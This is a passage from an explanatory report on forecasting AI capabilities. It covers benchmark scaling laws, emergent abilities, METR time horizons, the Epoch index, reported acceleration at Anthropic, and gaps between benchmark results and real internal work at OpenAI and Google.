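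The Apple fit also left out every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. On a test with 500 four-option questions, luck alone moves the score by about 2 points, so the smallest model in the made-up table could easily score below 25%. That would make Q negative and its logarithm undefined. Leaving out such runs is sensible, but it means the law covers only models that already score clearly above guessing.

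The range of model sizes matters for the same reason. When trained on 20 tokens per parameter, three of Gadre's four smallest models used less compute than the smallest run in the Apple fit. Gadre's smallest used about 10^16 operations. Krajewski and colleagues treated models of that scale as guessing, and used ten models trained with less than 10^17 operations to estimate the score expected from guessing.

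They also used a single recipe, with one data mixture, 20 tokens per parameter and carefully tuned settings. When they trained a second series on C4, a collection of English web text, the law still fitted eight of the tasks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed close to random guessing. So the law applies only to a given data mixture.

Finally, the two groups fitted different formulas. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line against transformed loss, so they counted an S-shaped curve as irregular. The Apple formula can describe some S-shaped curves.

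Together, the studies suggest that a developer can forecast a benchmark a short way ahead if the small models already score clearly above guessing and the training recipe stays fixed. Krajewski and colleagues say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. If every small model still scores no better than guessing, the developer can't use their formula to work out how much more compute a reliable forecast would need.

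### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and gives dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

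A flat curve can also lead people to conclude wrongly that more scale won't help. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the major changes they had proposed.

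In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises their argument that steady progress looks sudden under all-or-nothing scores but smooth and predictable under continuous measures.

If a task requires an exact answer of 50 tokens, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^50.

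| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Probability of all 50 being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% |

On a test with 200 such questions, the model in the first row would almost certainly score zero, and the model in the second row would get about one question right. A graph of the scores would look flat and then rise sharply, even though the accuracy per token had been improving all along. Giving partial credit or using a much larger test would show the early progress.

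Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even while the scores stayed near the level of random guessing. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

A smooth measure doesn't fully solve the forecasting problem either, because the user still needs the whole answer to be right. Suppose a developer predicts an accuracy per token of 0.97, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.96 to 0.98. The chance of a correct 50-token answer then ranges from 13% to 36%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on one measure and improves smoothly on another. Whether the ability is called emergent matters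 less to a forecaster than whether the smooth measure is precise enough to predict the useful one.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Some jumps in performance still appear when accuracy is replaced with a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) examined models at intermediate points in training on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval. It measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The paper therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This definition helps forecasters only once they have seen the threshold, because models whose loss is still above it don't show where it is.

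Other jumps come from hard limits on what a network can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. A network with too few layers can't solve the task however performance is measured, so not every jump is an artefact of the measure, though this task is artificial. The result also shows that a forecaster can sometimes predict a jump from knowledge of the task even when the curve shows no sign of it.

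According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some genuine discontinuities might exist. The evidence now supports the view that scoring explains many of the early examples, but not all. Claims that an unspecified ability will emerge at some larger scale are hard to falsify.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

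Multiple-choice questions have very short answers, so errors don't build up over a long sequence. Their scores are hard to predict for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced by following the calculation of a score step by step:

1. For each question, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
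2. Convert the logarithm to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

They did this for five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured the correlation between compute and the result for each question. On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting to a probability did not change the ranking of the models. After the third step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong reduced that share further.

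Loss can fail to predict accuracy on multiple-choice questions because accuracy also depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.10, one wrong option 0.12 and the other two 0.03 each. It gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer five times the probability that the small model did.

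Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, perhaps because larger models recognise plausible answers better. For any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. The Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation with compute, because it also depends on the wrong options.

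They also argue that averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these fluctuations. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the score only if one of them was close to beating the correct answer. To predict the score from first principles, a researcher would need a separate forecast for every option of every question, and nobody has yet shown that such forecasts are accurate.

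Krajewski and colleagues' results show that the total score can still follow a smooth curve over a limited range. But its shape depends on the test's questions and wrong options, so researchers have to measure it for each benchmark rather than derive it from the loss on the correct answers alone.

### When equal loss means equal ability

According to Lourie and colleagues, several groups, including Gadre's and Du's, have found that models with the same pre-training loss tend to have the same scores, even if one has more parameters and the other trained on more text. Loss can therefore stand in for scale, and a researcher can put models of different sizes on one curve, provided they trained on the same data.

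The regularity often fails when the training data differ. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with others trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better, with higher scores despite a worse loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code badly, but that hardly affects their ability to choose the ending of an English passage.

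Among models with the same loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage. Among models with the same loss on code, those trained on C4 did better. A developer who compares two training datasets by the loss on one body of text could therefore choose the wrong one.

Training after pre-training can break the regularity too, as Springer and colleagues found when longer pre-training led to worse scores after fine-tuning.

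Even with the same data, an average loss doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. One model might have the same average loss as another but predict ordinary prose slightly better and numbers much worse. The two would probably not do equally well on arithmetic.

### Scores that fall as models grow

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) by McKenzie and colleagues is the main study of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this can happen when a wrong answer is a more probable continuation of the text than the correct one. A larger model predicts text better, so it gives the wrong answer more consistently.

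One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50. Its expected value is -$35, so it was a bad bet even if the person happened to win. The prompt begins with several solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The final question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned from the examples that winning means the bet was good will answer wrongly.

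Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse than its predecessors. Scores on other tasks also follow a U-shape, falling and then recovering. A plausible explanation is that models can pick up a misleading pattern in the task before they can reliably do the intended calculation.

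Inverse scaling is a problem for both the direct and the two-step method, because most of their formulas can only rise or only fall. A broken power law can describe a U-shape, but only after the recovery has begun.

### Forecasts without a fixed formula

Since no simple formula fits every task, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts. They trained it on data from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with scores on 66 tasks. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores early in the run and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

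In the tests, the network predicted the rest of each new run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped law that Hu and colleagues fitted separately to each task. The network also did better on tasks left out of its training and on models of up to 12 billion parameters. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped law.

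Its stated uncertainty was fairly accurate as well. The ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

The comparison with the S-shaped law isn't entirely fair. Hu and colleagues gave that law the true later losses, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but it didn't use the new run's early scores. About 90% of the network's improvement came from its access to those scores and its greater flexibility, and the other 10% came from the probabilities of individual tokens. Adding the average loss to the early scores didn't improve the predictions, which suggests that a run's own scores predict its later scores better than its loss does.

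The method is most useful for deciding whether to continue a run that has already started. It needs data from the first part of the run, so it doesn't replace a forecast made before training a larger model. The tests covered only classification tasks, and results may differ on tasks where models write long answers.

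## Do trends across successive AI models continue?

AI ability has kept rising for years on the best-known trends, but not at a steady rate. Progress on several measures sped up around 2024, and a forecast that extended the older trend forward from early 2025 was nearly four times too low within a year.

### What a calendar trend adds together

A developer may change the scale, data, architecture, post-training, available tools and time spent reasoning before answering from one leading model to the next. Developers also spend more each year and target abilities that customers pay for or that well-known benchmarks test. A trend over time combines all these effects.

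An index of ability might rise by 15 points a year, with 6 points from more compute, 5 from better methods and 4 from training aimed at the tested skills. If compute stopped growing, the rise would slow to 9 points or fewer. Nobody could predict this slowdown from the graph alone, because the line would be the same if compute contributed 1 point, better methods 5 and targeted training 9.

A trend can also continue steadily while its cause changes. In 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of its models' pretraining loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between therefore came from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been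 improving again. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI used little held-out text and the models may not all split text into tokens in the same way. Still, anyone who extrapolated a single trend from those years was probably combining the effects of two different causes.

Extending a trend over calendar time means assuming that developers will keep changing how they build models at about the same pace and with about the same success.

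### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest took around 30 hours. A program scores every answer.
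2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and based the task lengths on the successful ones.
3. Have each AI model attempt the same tasks.
4. For each model, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs.
5. Plot the models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 4 has this form:

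P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and b = 0.86, a model would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of 8-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one fifth as long as 50% horizons, as in this example.

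A horizon of 60 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, so it depends on which people METR times. On a set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. But if every task length were wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line would move up or down and the doubling time would stay the same.

Across 13 models from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the growth rate could change and that real work might follow a different trend.

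### How Epoch builds its index

Most benchmarks are useful only for a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory:

S = 1/(1 + exp(-α·(C - D)))

S is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The number α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer search finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

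For example, suppose two benchmarks have α = 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with an ability of 130 would score 27% on the easier benchmark and 5% on the harder one, and a model with an ability of 150 would score 73% and 27%. Once some models have been tested on both benchmarks, the search can estimate the difference in difficulty. A later model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark then gets an ability of 160, even if it was never tested on the easier one.

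The index's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics, scaled to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 so that readers could compare it with the main index.

METR's curve uses the same formula, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the task length in place of difficulty. A linear rise in the index therefore corresponds loosely to exponential growth in the horizon, and the two trends may reflect the same progress.

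### Backtesting METR's trend

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated its horizon at around 50 minutes, which METR later revised to 60. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, or just under seven months, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is 60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours. METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours.

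The measurement is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even 5.3 hours is about two-thirds above the forecast. Reaching 5.3 hours in time would have required a doubling every 144 days, and reaching 12 hours required one every 97 days.

The forecast and the result also come from different sets of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks can't explain the whole miss, because part of it had already appeared on the old suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for a model released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the 2.5 hours the old trend gives for that date.

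The choice of success rate matters more than the task suite. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', while its 50% horizon was nearly 11 times longer. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the January update, noted that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay close to a straight line through earlier models. For someone who needs reliable results, these models were much less surprising than the 50% figures suggest.

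METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to put an upper limit on the model's horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the newer suite, and that METR staff called the measurement extremely noisy. Cotra, who works at METR, says the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

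People who expected a faster trend have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning could bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 3 hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so the trend had sped up, but by less than he had thought possible.

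In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had already raised the median above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 arrived a few weeks later and was only one doubling short of that median, with ten months left in the year. By March, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

METR has since tried to make the tests harder, and on 20 November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that called for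 judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks extend the range that METR can measure, but people's times on them are estimates, so errors in the estimates now affect the top of the curve. And the exponential applies mainly to work that a program can check. (Real research tasks inside OpenAI show much shorter horizons than the extrapolated trend, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.)

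### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A straight-line trend can appear to bend by chance, so Epoch AI tested for acceleration by checking which curves predict best. It used four measures: its main index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. For each, it compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

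Epoch backtested each curve by fitting it to the earliest models, predicting the later ones, then adding one more observation to the fit and repeating. It ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after the fitted data.

On three of the measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allow progress to speed up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data are consistent with either a single break or steady acceleration.

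Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. It also warns that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break with any confidence.

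The three measures that sped up are not fully independent, because all of them draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers automatically in these fields, and developers have concentrated their training there. The measures are good evidence that progress accelerated on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about ability in general.

Nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet. A forecaster with a perfect fit to the earlier data would still have missed the change, just as a forecaster can't locate a sharp break in a scaling law using only data from below it.

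### The acceleration at Anthropic

It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026, because much of the evidence is private. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They saw scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and held about 15 interviews.

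As quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

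METR attributes most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the estimate as about 80%. If the effects of the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR says the share is very uncertain and that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

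There is little public evidence for the attribution. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with it, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

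Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's work but said it was hard to tell by how much. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on whether the cause will keep growing, which is the most important question for a forecast.

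Another obvious explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic put more resources into its models. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, before the report came out. Anthropic's Mythos model was well above the earlier trend, but it was a single data point and might have reflected an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR saw the data, so its judgment is important evidence, but readers can't check it.

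dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a compromise. This pseudonymous forum user redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's Sonnet models, and found that a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration is harder to exclude with so few models. If this reading is right, someone who projects the full 1.9-fold pace forward will treat part of a single jump as permanent growth.

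The result also depends on the baseline and on which models are included. METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. An earlier estimate of 1.7 in one of Anthropic's documents rose to 1.9 after METR added unreleased models.

The doubling at Anthropic may be real but not apply to the whole industry, since OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller increase. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since late 2024. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports both figures, which cover different periods and may use different benchmarks. OpenAI also says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people remain central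 to its research.

### Three ways to extend the curve

If the trend is exponential, each doubling of the time horizon takes about as long as the last. This could happen because developers keep finding new sources of improvement about as fast as they exhaust old ones. Going from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to one of 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings. Models would reach 167 hours around May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and around April 2028 if each takes seven.

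Progress would be faster than exponential if better models shortened the time to the next improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time approaches 4/0.1 = 40 months as the number of doublings grows without limit. The curve reaches infinity at 40 months, so something must slow progress before then, but we can't tell from the curve what that will be or when it will happen.

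Growth could follow an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, or only the recent extra growth could level off. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their compute, but not once it used a large part. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, and growth would then continue at the old rate from that higher level.

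The table shows three made-up curves that start at 12 hours. The exponential one doubles every four months. In the faster one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-shaped one grows at about the same rate at first but levels off at 500 hours.

| Months after the start | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
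| 6 | 34 hours | 35 hours | 33 hours |
| 12 | 96 hours | 125 hours | 82 hours |
| 24 | 768 hours | 4,980 hours | 306 hours |

After six months the curves differ by less than 8%, while the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. Even after a year, the difference would be well within an interval that wide. To tell the curves apart, METR would need either far more tasks of 50 to 500 hours, with measured human completion times, or another two years of models.

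Data on what drives the trend could settle the question sooner. If spending drives it, progress should slow soon after spending does. If AI-assisted research drives it, developers should get more improvement from each unit of compute and each researcher, and the gain should keep growing as the AI assistants improve. A one-off jump would appear as a single model above the trend, followed by a return to the old slope. Tracking measures that developers don't target would also help, and WeirdML V2 seems to have been one. The companies already hold much of this information, and METR saw some of it at Anthropic. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

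### Whether the units support a shape at all

Some critics think the argument about the trend's shape is partly meaningless. To say that progress is speeding up, one needs an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal amounts of the thing measured, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. Nobody has shown that hours of time horizon or points on an index form such a scale for ability.

If hours measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours to Opus 4.6 at about 12 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which is ordinary progress. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the test results which has the right spacing, so we also can't tell whether ability is growing steadily or explosively.

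The same problem is harder to see in an index. Epoch's formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% on one test as equal to a rise from 50% to 73% because it uses a symmetrical S-shaped curve. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but give different spacing between points on the index. The statement that Anthropic made two years of progress in one year therefore assumes that a point near the top of its index represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

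Combining different tests could even make a steady trend appear to bend. METR's suite includes both single-step tasks that take a few seconds and projects that may need a hundred consecutive correct steps. As with exact answers of 50 tokens, a small gain in the reliability of each step greatly raises the chance of completing a long project but barely affects a single-step task. As models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, steady improvement in each step could have looked like a sudden acceleration. Many of the harder reasoning benchmarks in Epoch's index also date from around 2024, so the two trends may share the same distortion. That would be consistent with the lack of a break in WeirdML V2, although its record is so short that it is consistent with almost any trend.

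The trends are useful despite this objection, because a forecast can name a threshold and a date, and the spacing of the scale doesn't affect whether that forecast comes true. Under the old trend, models should have reached a 12-hour horizon in March 2027. They reached it in February 2026, about 13 months early, and that is true whether the horizon is measured in hours, logarithms or any other unit that keeps the models in order. The spacing also doesn't matter when comparing how long two developers take to get from one fixed level to another. The critics rule out comparing the speed of progress over different parts of the scale, unless someone first gives a reason to think that the units mean the same in both.

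A smooth change of scale can bend a straight trend line but can't put a sharp corner in it. An abrupt break therefore needs another explanation, such as a new kind of model or a trend that joins results from two tests. A gradual bend is much weaker evidence of such a cause.

### How to build an interval from past errors

Forecasters of other technologies have also had to extend trends without knowing their causes. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) studied the costs of 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is an average decline plus a random shock, and later shocks don't systematically offset earlier ones. They then made forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and recorded the errors.

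In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error is:

variance = s²·(k + k²/m)

Here s is the typical size of a yearly shock, k is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term k comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The term k²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which adds the same mistake every year. This second term is large when the record is short, and it exceeds the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

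If a horizon has yearly shocks of half a doubling and its trend is estimated from five past yearly changes, the typical forecast error is 0.55 doublings after one year, or a factor of 1.5. The error grows to a factor of 1.8 after two years, 3 after five and nearly 7 after ten. Farmer and Lafond found that a version of the model with correlated shocks described actual forecast errors well. When they divided each error by its predicted size, the errors of very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

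A forecaster can do something similar for AI without trusting any particular formula:

1. Go back to a past date and hide everything after it, including later corrections to the data.
2. Fit the trend and forecast 6, 12 and 24 months ahead.
3. Record each error in doublings, so that errors from different years are comparable.
4. Repeat this from many dates, and keep the errors for each distance separate.
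5. Put a range around today's forecast that would have contained, say, 80% of the past results at the same distance.

METR's trend has too short a history for its forecasts to be tested properly. Forecasts made a few months apart share most of their data, so they tend to miss in the same direction and count as little more than one test. Farmer and Lafond could pool errors across dozens of technologies, and they used costs measured in money, which has a natural zero. AI forecasters have a handful of related measures that depend on many of the same models.

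Even one miss gives some idea of how large forecast errors can be, though. The forecast of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 was 1.9 doublings too low after 11 months. A forecaster who starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and expects a doubling every four months would predict 96 hours for February 2027. Allowing for another error of the same size in either direction gives a range of about 26 to 360 hours, which includes all three curves in the table.

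## Do test results carry over to real work and wide deployment?

Models complete much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than their test results suggest. If the gap between tests and real work stays constant, forecast capabilities arrive two or three years late at most. If the gap grows, the delay grows with it, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Behaviours too rare to appear in a test may also appear once a model is widely deployed and used millions of times.

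### What models complete inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI reported how often its coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged each outcome and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

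The first two columns of figures in the table are estimates OpenAI published in November for tasks that agents completed on their own. The horizons come from drawing METR's success curve through each month's two rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours in the two bands.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
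| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough, since they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon for "research" averages over these differences, so it can change when researchers delegate different work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents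 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better delegation choices could explain part of the improvement.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the chart shows 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes. It covers only one period, so it gives no information about growth.

### The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

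Naam, a technology writer, compared these figures with the horizons forecasters would expect for the same companies' models. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's index score gives a rough horizon even if METR never tested the model. He found that horizons inferred this way were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one, which he puts at 16 minutes after adjustments, and 41 times as long as Google's. That implies inferred horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google.

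The inferred horizons are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. If the newer models did no better than that on METR's tasks, the gaps would still be about 15-fold and 27-fold, so the extrapolation isn't the main cause of them.

Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. This allowance has a large effect at 80% success. Suppose 15% of requests are bound to fail, and that on the rest, the workable requests, the model follows METR's curve with the slope of b = 0.86 used earlier. To complete 80% of all requests, it must complete 94% of the workable ones. A model with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on workable requests would have an 80% horizon of 6 minutes on all requests, while its 50% horizon would shrink by only a third. If more than 20% of requests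 were bound to fail, no model could reach 80% at any length.

The allowance is therefore reasonable, and with it the gap is smaller than in the raw data. But its size is uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI can read the requests. Naam says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two companies' horizons may not be comparable.

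Part of the gap probably comes from measuring different people's time. METR's task lengths come mostly from skilled people who were new to the task, while OpenAI's classifier may estimate the time of a researcher who knows the code. On METR's own software, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. Dividing METR's horizons by that range would leave gaps of only about 2 to 7 times for OpenAI, and 2 to 8 for Google if its estimates work the same way. That speed difference comes from a small set of tasks, so it may not apply to other work. Even if it explains part of the gap, a forecast of when AI will do a week of an expert's work still has to use experts' hours.

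Both METR's tests and OpenAI's November figures count only work done without help, so help doesn't explain the gap either. That standard does affect what the gap means for productivity, because an agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task fails, but may still have saved its user most of a day.

### A constant gap or a growing one

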